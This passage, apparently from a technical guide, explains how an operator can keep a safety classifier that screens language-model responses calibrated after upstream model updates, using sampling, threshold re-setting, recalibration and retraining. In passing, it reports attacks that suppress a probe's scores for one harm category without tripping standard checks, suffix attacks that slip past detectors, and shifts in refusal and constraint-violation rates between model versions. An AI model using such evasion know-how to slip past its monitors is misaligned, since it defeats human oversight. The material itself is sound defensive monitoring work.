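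Such changes occur between versions. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts, with five attempts at each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. If both directions were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way only about once in four million times. Comparing versions prompt by prompt makes a change much easier to see than comparing their overall refusal rates.

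Some other updates have had the opposite effect. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than the ones they replaced, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, including Grok, where it rose from 40.0% to 62.8%. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model will produce fewer harmful responses.

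This can also happen when the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under the same API name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The style of a response can affect the guard's accuracy even when the correct label stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that putting responses into bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of every safety classifier tested, while rewriting them as stories reduced accuracy.

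### How many harmless responses to check

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a simple rule for the number of harmless items:

n = 4/(r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the margin of error as a fraction of p. The rule comes from the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion, which is about 2√(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the margin is about 2√(p/n). Setting this equal to r × p and solving for n gives the rule.

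| Target false-positive rate | Within half of its value | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

To measure a 1% false positive rate to within a quarter of its value (0.75% to 1.25%), the operator needs 4/(0.25² × 0.01) = 6,400 harmless responses. If the rate has risen to 3.4%, the operator can measure it more precisely with the same set, to within about 14% of its value, because the set now contains 217 false positives instead of 64. To check roughly whether the rate has doubled, 1,600 responses may be enough.

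The rule assumes that the items are independent. Four responses to each of 1,600 prompts give less information than one response to each of 6,400, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. The prompts should also match the mix of requests in real traffic, or the result will apply to some other group of users.

The operator can label only the responses that the guard flags, rather than all 6,400. About 99.8% of responses to ordinary prompts are harmless, so the operator can use the total as the number of harmless ones. The guard flags about 74 responses before the update, including about ten harmful ones, and about 230 after the half-standard-deviation rise. A reviewer could read either set in a day or two.

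### Why the miss rate is harder to measure

The operator needs harmful responses to measure the miss rate, but a random sample contains very few. In the running example, 10,000 random responses include about 20 harmful ones, and the corrector misses about four of them. Four misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Measuring a 20% miss rate to within a quarter of its value, or 5 percentage points, requires about 256 harmful responses. (A rate this large is too big to ignore the factor 1 − p, so n = 4 × 0.8/(0.25² × 0.2).) Harmful responses make up 0.2% of traffic, so finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 128,000 responses, more than a day's output.

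Finding no misses in a small sample is also weak evidence that the miss rate has held. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 samples from a model with rare failures typically contain none, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not an estimate of it. The corrector in the running example lets through 40 harmful responses per 100,000, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain no misses about 45% of the time. Even if misses were three times as common, such a sample would contain none 9% of the time.

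### Sampling by score

The operator can find more misses for the same effort by labelling suspicious responses more often than others. To keep its estimate of total misses correct on average, it needs to know each response's chance of selection and weight each labelled response by 1 divided by that chance. A response with a one-in-five chance, for example, counts as five.

Suppose a second, independent guard scores the 98,842 responses that the corrector passes each day. The 5,000 highest-scoring responses contain 36 of the 40 misses, and the other 93,842 contain four. The operator labels 1,000 responses from each group. In the high-scoring group, the operator should find about seven misses, and each counts as five, for an estimate of about 35. In the other group, the operator will usually find none, but any miss found there counts as 94.

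A random sample of 2,000 from all passed responses would contain less than one miss on average. Its estimate of the daily total of misses would have a standard error of 44, compared with 23 when sampling by score. Both are large for a true total of 40, but if the operator repeats the scored sample every day for a week, the standard error of the weekly average falls to about 9.

Pinterest has used a system of this kind every day for more than a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing items by risk score as well as by number of views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. The system adds a small constant to every item's score so that every item, including violations that score close to zero,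 has some chance of selection.

Sampling too heavily toward high scores makes the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulations, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then had enormous weights. Less accurate scores widened the margin of error but left the estimates correct on average. This is useful after an update, when the operator doesn't yet know how well any score works.

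The corrector's own score is a poor way to find its misses, because the misses are harmful responses that it scored low. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small probes to predict when a guard's verdict was wrong. Probes that read the guard's internal state found 9 to 49 percentage points more of the harmful items it had missed than probes that read only its score. An operator can use such probes if it runs an open guard itself.

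Many operators will use a language model to do the labelling, and for rare events its false positives can swamp the result. If θ is the true share of harmful items, r the share of them that the labeller recognises and f its own false-positive rate, the measured share is

θ_measured = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Among the responses that the corrector passes, θ is 40/98,842, or 0.04%. A labeller with r = 90% and f = 0.1% would find 36 of the 40 misses a day but add 99 false ones, for a measured share of 0.136%. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction, which solves the equation for θ:

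θ = (θ_measured − f)/(r − f)

This gives the right answer if f is 0.1%. If the operator mistakenly believes f is 0.12%, it will estimate 18 misses a day instead of 40. It is safer to have a person check every response that the labeller labels as harmful, usually about ten in a sample of 2,000. The vendor may also update the labelling model, so the operator should test it regularly on responses that people have labelled.

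### Held-back cases for each kind of harm

An overall miss rate can hide a failure on one subject. Shire and Kim showed this by attacking their own probes. They trained a model so that prompts from one category of harm received lower scores while everything else stayed nearly the same. In three of five attempts on one of the three categories, the probe caught at least 10 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts, but neither AUROC nor the estimated-rate check raised an alarm.

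Shire and Kim then tried what they call a canary, a set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category that they had kept out of all training and testing. The canary compares the share of prompts caught in each category before and after the update, and raises an alarm if the largest fall exceeds a limit. It detected all eight cases in which the stronger version of the attack had worked. But they designed it after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker had tried to get around it. Its estimate of the loss was also imprecise, falling within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases.

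An honest vendor can cause the same pattern by accident, for example by improving a model's refusals on one subject while weakening them on another. After each update, an operator whose guard reads responses has to send stored harmful prompts to the new version and label what comes back. Rescoring stored harmful responses isn't enough, because the guard will give the same text the same score. If the new version answers one in five prompts harmfully, the operator needs 300 prompts per category to get 60 harmful responses. That sample is large enough to measure a guard's 80% catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, which would reveal a collapse but not a slow decline.

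The operator should keep these prompts out of the corrector's training data and away from anyone who tunes the threshold, because a corrector that has learned the test cases will pass even if it fails on new ones. The results also shouldn't replace the estimate from live traffic, because prompts written to provoke harm may draw easier or harder responses than real users do.

### Choosing between no action, a new threshold and retraining

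Medicine has more experience with this decision because hospitals use statistical models of patient risk that become outdated as treatments and patients change. *Learning from drops* recommends a light adjustment when a model still ranks patients well but predicts systematically wrong risks, and a fuller revision when the link between the predictors and the outcome has changed. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* turns this into a series of statistical tests, from no change through two levels of recalibration to a complete refit.

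In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, simple recalibration did at least as well as either that series of tests or always refitting, which often needed far more data. Every form of updating was better than none. Refitting takes more labels because it estimates more parameters, and this also applies to a guard, which has far more parameters than these clinical models.

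Sandoval and Topcu reached a similar result with a guard. In 100 simulated episodes, they added new kinds of harmful content to the guard's traffic and tried to repair the probes around the guard before retraining the guard itself. Repairing the probes was enough in 79 episodes and used a median of 600 labels. They accepted a repair only if the share of harmful content caught fell by at most 5 percentage points and the over-blocking rate rose by at most 5 points. The over-blocking limit would be far too loose for an operator with a 1% target, because it would allow a rate of 6%.

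Setting a new threshold is the easiest repair, and it brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases of Shire and Kim's first group. It is enough only if the corrector still catches enough harmful responses afterwards. To check, the operator can move the threshold until the corrector flags 1% of the harmless replayed responses, then count the harmful ones it flags. Duan recorded this figure, which is a more direct measure than AUROC of how much harm the corrector still catches.

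The table applies this to the running example, which targets 1% false positives and 80% of harmful responses caught. It uses Shire and Kim's limits of half and double the target false-positive rate, and a tolerance of 5 points for the catch rate. Checking the catch rate to that tolerance takes about 256 labelled harmful responses. An operator for whom wrongly blocked answers are a serious problem may want narrower limits, since a false-positive rate just under 2% would pass and still add almost 1,000 false positives a day.

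| False-positive rate at the old threshold | Harmful responses caught | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | At least 75% at the old threshold, with no sharp fall in any category | No action |
| 0.5% to 2% | At least 75% at the old threshold, but many more harmful responses reach users because the new version writes more of them | Re-set the threshold to catch more, and accept more false positives |
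| 0.5% to 2% | Below 75% at the old threshold, but at least 75% at a new threshold that gives 1% false positives | Re-set the threshold |
| Below 0.5% or above 2% | At least 75% at a new threshold that gives 1% false positives | Re-set the threshold |
| Below 0.5% or above 2% | Too few labelled harmful responses to tell | Re-set the threshold for now, and label more responses before deciding whether to retrain |
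| Any | Below 75% even at a new threshold that gives 1% false positives | Retrain |
| Any | A sharp fall in one category that a new threshold doesn't fix | Retrain with new examples from that category |

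## Re-setting thresholds and recalibrating scores

The easiest repair after an update is to change only the corrector's threshold. To do this, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set the new threshold near the tenth-highest score, so that 1% of the prompts scored at or above it. They needed no new labels, because the prompts hadn't changed.

An operator whose guard reads responses has to replay the prompts to get new responses, but a reviewer needs to check only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the operator replays 6,400 ordinary prompts and sorts the responses by score. The reviewer reads down from the top, sets aside any harmful responses, and stops at the 64th harmless one. The score of that response is the new threshold, since 64 is 1% of 6,400. With the error rates of the running example, the reviewer reaches it after reading about 74 responses.

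In the nine cases of Shire and Kim's first group, re-setting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored prompts, and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh ones. These figures are averages over many random splits of the prompts, but an operator re-sets the threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts, there is a 95% chance that the actual rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 6,400, the range is 0.8% to 1.3%.

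Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore the old catch rate. After the Mistral 7B update that caused the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second dataset, the catch rate after the same update and a re-set was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cases, the rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

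Shire and Kim got worse results from a more elaborate repair, which converted the new model's activations back into the old model's terms and kept the old threshold. In the first group, one version of this conversion left the false-positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases, and another did so in six.

### Choosing the harmless items

The new threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only if real traffic resembles the reference set. In November 2026, *Beyond AUROC* set detector thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts. It then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the underlying model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate.

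The problem also appeared outside MTK. On another collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%. The small sample did not cause the problem, because MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false-positive rates.

When the researchers set MTK's thresholds on real prompts instead, the false positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the detector was also weaker than it had seemed: on Llama 2, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. An operator that tests with curated prompts can therefore overestimate its protection and underestimate its false positives. A stored sample of its own users' requests is a better reference set.

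Operators can also reset the threshold using unlabelled live traffic, choosing a value that makes the corrector flag the same share of traffic as before. Shire and Kim found that this worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

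Keeping the number of flags fixed makes the corrector more lenient when the model becomes more dangerous. In the running example, the corrector flags 1,158 responses a day. If harmful responses increase from 200 to 1,000 a day, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the number of flags the same. The false-positive rate drops to about 0.45%, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 71%. About 290 harmful responses a day then get through, compared with 200 if the operator had kept the false-positive rate at 1%.

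Whatever reference set the operator uses, it must protect the set from tampering, because a few planted items can ruin the new threshold.

### A score scale that keeps its meaning

A large organisation may have several thresholds on the same corrector. One team might block responses with high scores, another might send those with medium scores to reviewers, and a third might log anything slightly suspicious. Changing every threshold after every update is tedious, and someone may forget one.

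Berlin avoids this by changing the scores instead. At each release, a new table converts the model's raw scores to a fixed scale, where each value corresponds to a particular false-positive rate.

| Score on the fixed scale | Share of harmless items at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

The scale is logarithmic between these anchors, so a rate of 0.3% corresponds to a score of about 0.40. The procedure has four steps:

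1. Score a large set of harmless items with the new release and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Assign a false-positive rate to each score according to its rank. The k-th highest of n scores gets (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365). This is slightly below k/n, which tends to overstate the rate on new items.
3. Find the raw score that matches each of about 10,000 false-positive rates, interpolating where no item has exactly that rate.
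4. Pair each of these raw scores with its value on the fixed scale, and deploy the resulting table with the release.

Suppose 1% of harmless responses had a raw score of at least 0.62 before an update, and 1% score at least 0.78 after it. The old table converted 0.62 to 0.30, and the new one converts 0.78 to 0.30, so a team that sends everything above 0.30 to reviewers doesn't have to change anything.

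Berlin tested the scale on credit-card fraud, not on language-model output. The detector was a simple classifier, and the conversion table came from 59,706 genuine transactions. The table below shows the result on 139,315 others.

| Score on the fixed scale | Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

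For intended rates down to 0.1%, the error was at most 2.3% of the intended rate. At 0.01% it was 7.2%, but that figure depends on only 13 transactions, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin also mentions that 24 of the transactions used for fitting shared the highest score, so no threshold could produce a rate between zero and 0.04% on that data, which is hard to reconcile with the result at 0.01%. Many guards also give many responses almost identical scores, so an operator may find that the strictest part of the scale doesn't work.

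The test shows that the table can be accurate, but it covered only one version of the detector, so it doesn't show how well thresholds keep working through a series of real updates. The scale also doesn't measure the catch rate, and a value of 0.30 doesn't mean that an item has a 30% chance of being harmful.

### Recalibrating probabilities

Some operators do need a true probability, for example to weigh the cost of a human review against the expected harm. The three common ways to correct a guard's probabilities all learn from labelled examples. Let z be the guard's raw value for "unsafe" minus its raw value for "safe", so its original score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

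Temperature scaling divides z by a single number T:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

The operator chooses the temperature T that makes the observed labels most probable. If items with a score of 0.97 are harmful only 85% of the time, T is about 2, because the log-odds z is 3.48 at 0.97 and half that, 1.73, at 0.85.

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.03. If most harmless responses scored 0.001, the guard would then predict that about 3% of traffic is harmful, when the true share in the running example is 0.2%.

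Platt scaling can avoid this because it has a second parameter, b, which can lower all the probabilities together:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled items by score and finds the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as the score rises. It doesn't assume a formula relating the two. Suppose the items fall into three equally large groups, from lowest score to highest, and 10%, 30% and 20% of the items in them are harmful. The third group's rate is lower than the second's, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 25%.

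Liu and colleagues found only modest gains from temperature scaling. They chose the temperature on one dataset and applied it to four sets of responses. The average calibration error fell for eight of nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated. They also tried a method that needs no labels and corrects for the verdict a guard gives on blank text. On responses, this raised the average error for seven of the nine guards.

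*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels each method needs to recalibrate a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. The researchers recalibrated the model separately for each group of similar decisions. The last three rows of the table give the number of labels per group at which each method had cut the calibration error by more than about a third.

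| Repair | What it can correct | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The false-positive rate at one threshold | For responses, only the highest-scoring ones |
| Fixed score scale | The false-positive rate at every threshold | As above, from a larger sample for strict thresholds |
| Temperature scaling | Scores that are too extreme or too cautious | 10 |
| Platt scaling | The same, plus scores that are generally too high or too low | 20 |
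| Isotonic regression | Any distortion that leaves the scores in order | 80 |

Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling with 40 or more labels per group. With 320 labels per group, its error was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) recommends 50 to 200 labels for refitting a temperature.

These numbers are too low for a random sample, because 200 random responses in the running example would usually contain no harmful ones. The operator therefore has to collect extra harmful examples and then correct for the oversampling.

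*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that a constant prediction can look well calibrated if it matches the overall rate of the outcome. In the running example, a guard that gave every response a probability of 0.2% would have a calibration error close to zero but would be useless. The paper therefore relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless).

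### When the share of harmful responses changes

Probabilities also become wrong when harmful responses become more or less common, even if each kind of response still looks the same to the guard. The correction works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If p is the old probability, π₀ the old share of harmful items and π₁ the new share, the new probability q follows from

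q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If a safer version reduces the harmful share from 0.2% to 0.05%, the correction multiplies the odds by about a quarter. A score of 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of about 1 to 1, or a probability of about 50%.

The same formula corrects for a labelled set with extra harmful examples. If half of the set is harmful, a response that is 97% likely to be harmful in that set is only about 6% likely to be harmful in traffic where 0.2% of responses are harmful.

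The operator can estimate the new share without labels using expectation maximisation, which starts with a guess, corrects every probability to match it, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested this after a variant of temperature scaling that also corrects an overall bias towards one answer. On two datasets, one of them about hate speech, the combination had the lowest calibration error under a changed share for 13 of 14 pairs of model and dataset, and in one case the error was 0.035, compared with 0.271 without recalibration. In 31 of 35 pairs, the change of share increased the error more after ordinary temperature scaling alone than it did for the raw probabilities.

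This may work less well when harm is very rare. If the probabilities of harm assigned to harmless responses are too high by 0.1 percentage points on average, an estimated share of 0.2% rises to about 0.3%. The correction also assumes that the kinds of harmful responses stay the same, and an update can easily change them.

### Guarantees for a new threshold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an operator can get some assurance that the new threshold will meet its target on future traffic. The paper's monitor uses another model to score a response while the upstream model is still writing it, and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold.

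The first method, conformal risk control, guarantees the false-positive rate on average. If the operator has n harmless responses and k of them would cause an alarm, it picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With a 1% target and 1,000 harmless responses, k can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 responses, even k = 0 misses the target, so the method can't give a usable threshold. The target is met on average over many possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one threshold may still exceed 1%.

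The second method limits that risk, for example by ensuring that the threshold meets the target for at least 95% of calibration sets. With the statistical bound that Schirmer and colleagues use, the threshold can then produce only three false alarms on 1,000 harmless responses, instead of nine. The typical false-positive rate would be about 0.4%, but the corrector in the running example would catch about 70% of harmful responses instead of 80%.

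Both methods can also limit the miss rate, using harmful responses instead of harmless ones. But a single threshold can't guarantee both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate, and when Schirmer and colleagues required a low miss rate, false alarms were frequent.

In tests on two sets of harmful conversations, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit. The catch rate depended on the model that did the checking. It was close to 100% for a model trained for the task on similar data, but stayed below 80% for Llama Guard on the other dataset. The listed targets range from 5% to 50%, so the results provide little evidence about a 1% target.

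Both guarantees require calibration data and future traffic to come from the same distribution. Responses from the old version and curated prompts don't meet this condition. The guarantees also lapse at the next silent update.

### Adjusting the threshold continuously

Online methods keep correcting the threshold as labels arrive, so they don't need to know when the model changed. A well-known one is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) designed for prediction ranges, such as a range that should contain a stock's volatility 90% of the time. After each outcome, it applies the rule

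α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate the method currently aims for, err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The method lowers α_t after an error and raises it slightly after each success. On the four stocks presented in detail, the share of correct ranges stayed near 90%. A fixed rule performed badly at times, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

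To apply the rule to a corrector, an operator can count each harmless response as one step and each false positive as an error. The operator then sets the threshold so that a share α_t of the stored harmless scores lies above it. If the target false positive rate is 1% and γ is 0.0005, each false positive lowers α_t by 0.0495 percentage points, and each harmless response that the corrector passes raises it by 0.0005 points.

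Now an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, and the false-positive rate jumps from 1% to 3.4%. If the corrector flags three of the next 100 harmless responses, α_t falls from 1% to

1% − 3 × 0.0495% + 97 × 0.0005% = 0.90%

The table shows how this continues on average.

| Harmless responses since the update | α_t | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 0.58% | 2.1% |
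| 1,000 | 0.38% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.26% | 1.1% |

The operator can assume that every response the corrector passes is harmless, because only 40 in 98,842 are harmful. Reviewers then need to read only the flagged responses, about 40 of the 2,000. The operator can't estimate the miss rate this way, because the misses are among the passed responses, which nobody reads.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 with a target of 10%. With the same step size and a 1% target, three false positives in quick succession would push α_t below zero, and the corrector would stop flagging anything until enough harmless responses had raised α_t again. For a safety corrector, this is worse than the problem the adjustment was meant to fix.

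The method's guarantee makes no assumption about how the data change. After N steps, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γN)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above, this is about 1,981/N, so it takes nearly 400,000 harmless responses to guarantee an average within half a percentage point of the target. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A corrector that flagged everything on one day in a hundred and nothing on the other 99 would satisfy it.

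### Late and missing labels

The rule assumes that each label arrives before the next decision. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delays can make such a method overshoot, because it makes many more decisions before the labels show the effect of its last adjustment. Suppose the labels for the 2,000 responses in the table arrive together at the end of the day. The threshold hasn't moved during the day, so there are 68 false positives. Applying the rule 2,000 times then takes α_t from 1% to −1.4%, and the corrector stops flagging anything. To prevent this, the paper's method averages the errors in each batch and makes one adjustment per batch, which requires a different step size.

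Another solution, from *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), is to run several copies of the method in turn, so that each copy receives the label for its last decision before making its next one, but each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. The paper's limit on total extra loss grows with the cube root of the delay, so a delay of eight decisions doubles the limit and a delay of 2,000 makes it about 13 times as large.

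Missing labels can bias the result permanently. If the operator learns of false positives only from users' complaints, and users complain about half of them, the method settles at a measured error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. Reviewing every flag in a random sample avoids this bias. For most operators, re-setting the threshold daily or weekly from such a sample is probably safer than adjusting it after every response.

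### When recalibration is not enough

None of these repairs changes how the corrector ranks responses, except that isotonic regression can create ties. If the update has made the corrector worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, a new threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

In the running example, the average scores of harmful and harmless responses are about 3.2 standard deviations apart. Suppose an update reduces the gap to 2.5. AUROC falls only from 0.987 to 0.961, but with the threshold re-set to 1% false positives, the corrector catches 57% of harmful responses instead of 80%, and 86 a day get through instead of 40. Restoring the 80% catch rate would produce nearly 4,900 false positives a day. The drop in the catch rate will show up when it is checked at the re-set threshold, as described earlier.

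When the corrector misses most of one category of harm, a new threshold may or may not help. *Beyond AUROC* contains an example of each case, both involving attacks that add a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. The attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would fix the problem if the operator can tolerate the extra false positives.

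On Llama 3, another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.09 for the same type of attack, meaning a harmless prompt scored higher than an attack 91% of the time. A threshold low enough to catch these attacks would also block most ordinary users, so the operator would have to retrain the detector or add a different one.

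## Retraining the corrector and running the service meanwhile

When no threshold restores an acceptable catch rate, the operator has to retrain the corrector on responses from the new version. This can take from a day to several weeks, depending mostly on how quickly people can label the responses. Until then, the operator has to run the service with a corrector it knows to be faulty, or find a substitute.

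### The retraining procedure

The work has six steps:

1. Replay. Divide the stored prompts into a training set and a test set, keeping variants of the same prompt together. Then send them all to the new version with the production system prompt and settings.
2. Label. Judge each response against the written policy, because the labels of the old responses may not fit the new ones.
3. Combine. Add the labelled responses from earlier versions.
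4. Refit. Start from the corrector's original base model, so that a bad round of training leaves no trace in the next one.
5. Test. Set a new threshold and measure both error rates on the held-out replays, for each category of harm. Test on old responses too, in case the vendor withdraws the update.
6. Release in stages. Let the new corrector score live traffic without acting on it, then let it act on a small share of traffic, then on all of it.

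The security company Sangfor has run a similar loop since April 2026 on a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that screens customers' traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining. Each began when staff confirmed a new kind of attack or harm and supplied at least 30 examples. Language models expanded these into about 4,000 labelled examples and checked them. The company then retrained the guard from its base model on everything it had kept from earlier rounds. A round took about 16 hours: two of staff time, five to write the examples, three to check them and six to train. Two of the six rounds needed another eight hours of corrective training. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand.

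Sangfor releases a new guard if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points. This rule is too loose for an operator with a 1% false-positive target. In one of the company's tests, a guard with an F1 of 94.0, just below the minimum, wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless items, which would be almost 8,000 a day in the running example. An operator should base its release rule on the false-positive rate and the catch rate instead.

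Sangfor was responding to new threats, not to a change in an upstream model. An operator facing an update has one advantage over Sangfor, because it can use replay to collect the new version's real responses instead of inventing them.

While the new corrector runs silently, reviewers need to read only the responses on which it and the old corrector disagree, since the others can't affect the comparison. When the new corrector starts to act on 1% of traffic, it handles 1,000 responses a day and should flag about ten harmless ones. If its true false-positive rate is 3.4%, it will flag about 34, which reviewers would notice within a day. But those 1,000 responses contain only two harmful ones, so this stage of the release provides almost no information about misses.

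### When the labelling model changes

Many operators will have a vendor's language model do most of the labelling. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano, which agreed fairly closely with human labels on two datasets (kappas of 0.84 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The vendor can update this model too, and the damage is hard to see. Suppose one version labelled the 2,000 old responses and a stricter version labels the new ones. The upstream model will seem to have become more harmful, and the retrained corrector will learn the labeller's new strictness as if it were a fault in the upstream model.

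To prevent this, the operator can request a fixed snapshot of the labelling model and record the snapshot's name with every label. Before each batch, the operator should have the labelling model judge the same few hundred responses that people have already labelled, including many borderline ones. If its verdicts have changed, the operator has to relabel the old responses with the current model or return to using human labellers.

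### Choosing what to train on

The corrector learns most from responses it currently gets wrong, but it also needs some that it gets right. Ming and colleagues had the deployed guard judge every new example eight times. They kept all the examples on which it ever erred or was unsure, plus a quarter to a half as many easy ones. Training on this selection worked about as well as training on all 4,000 new examples. When they left out the easy examples, F1 fell by about nine points on both threats they tested. For gambling requests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

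*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 800 examples to update a toxicity classifier for a new dataset of hate speech. The old classifier caught 71.1% of the toxic comments. Updating it on a random balanced sample raised this to 81.7%, while updating it instead on likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases raised it to 85.2%.

This is weaker evidence for difficult examples than it seems. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifiers' thresholds on the new dataset, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments, while the old classifier kept a threshold from its original data. Resetting the threshold alone might have produced much of the gain. The published accuracy figures also imply that the share of harmless comments flagged rose from about 63% to 71%. The figures for missed comments imply that 43% of the test comments were toxic in the random-sample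 run but 55% in the other, although both runs should have used the same test set.

### A worked proposal for 50 new labels and 2,000 old ones

Shortly after an update, an operator might have 50 labelled responses from the new version and 2,000 from the old one. The weather services' methods suggest three ways to use the two sets together. All numbers here are invented, and no published experiment appears to have tested the proposal below on a corrector after a vendor's update.

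A weather service's old forecasts show the errors of a model it no longer uses, so they can mislead the new correction. Old responses may also become less relevant to a guard after an update, but their labels stay correct as long as the policy doesn't change. A response that explained how to build a weapon, for example, is still harmful. The operator can therefore keep old responses at full weight when retraining the guard itself, as Sangfor does.

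Down-weighting makes more sense for simple adjustments that depend on the current mix of responses, such as the constant b in Platt scaling. Suppose an estimate of this constant from n responses has a standard error of σ/√n, and the update has changed its correct value by D. If the new responses receive a share s of the total weight, the expected squared error is

(1 − s)²(D² + σ²/2000) + s²σ²/50

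The first term is the error from the old responses, which are out of date by D and also subject to chance. The second is the chance error from the 50 new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

s = (D² + σ²/2000) / (D² + σ²/2000 + σ²/50)

| Change caused by the update (D) | Best share for the new responses | Typical error, new responses only | Typical error, all weighted equally | Typical error, best blend |
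|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0.14σ | 0.02σ | 0.02σ |
| 0.1σ | 34% | 0.14σ | 0.10σ | 0.08σ |
| 0.25σ | 76% | 0.14σ | 0.24σ | 0.12σ |
| 0.5σ | 93% | 0.14σ | 0.49σ | 0.14σ |

Old data help a lot after a small change but hardly at all after a large one. The Canadian service's rule would give the 50 new cases about 27% of the weight, which is close to ideal for a change of 0.08σ but far too little for one of 0.5σ.

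The operator won't know D and can't estimate it precisely from 50 responses. The old and new estimates have to differ by almost 0.3σ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A share of 75% is a reasonable compromise, because the typical error then stays between 0.11σ and 0.16σ in every row of the table. Each new response would count as much as 120 old ones.

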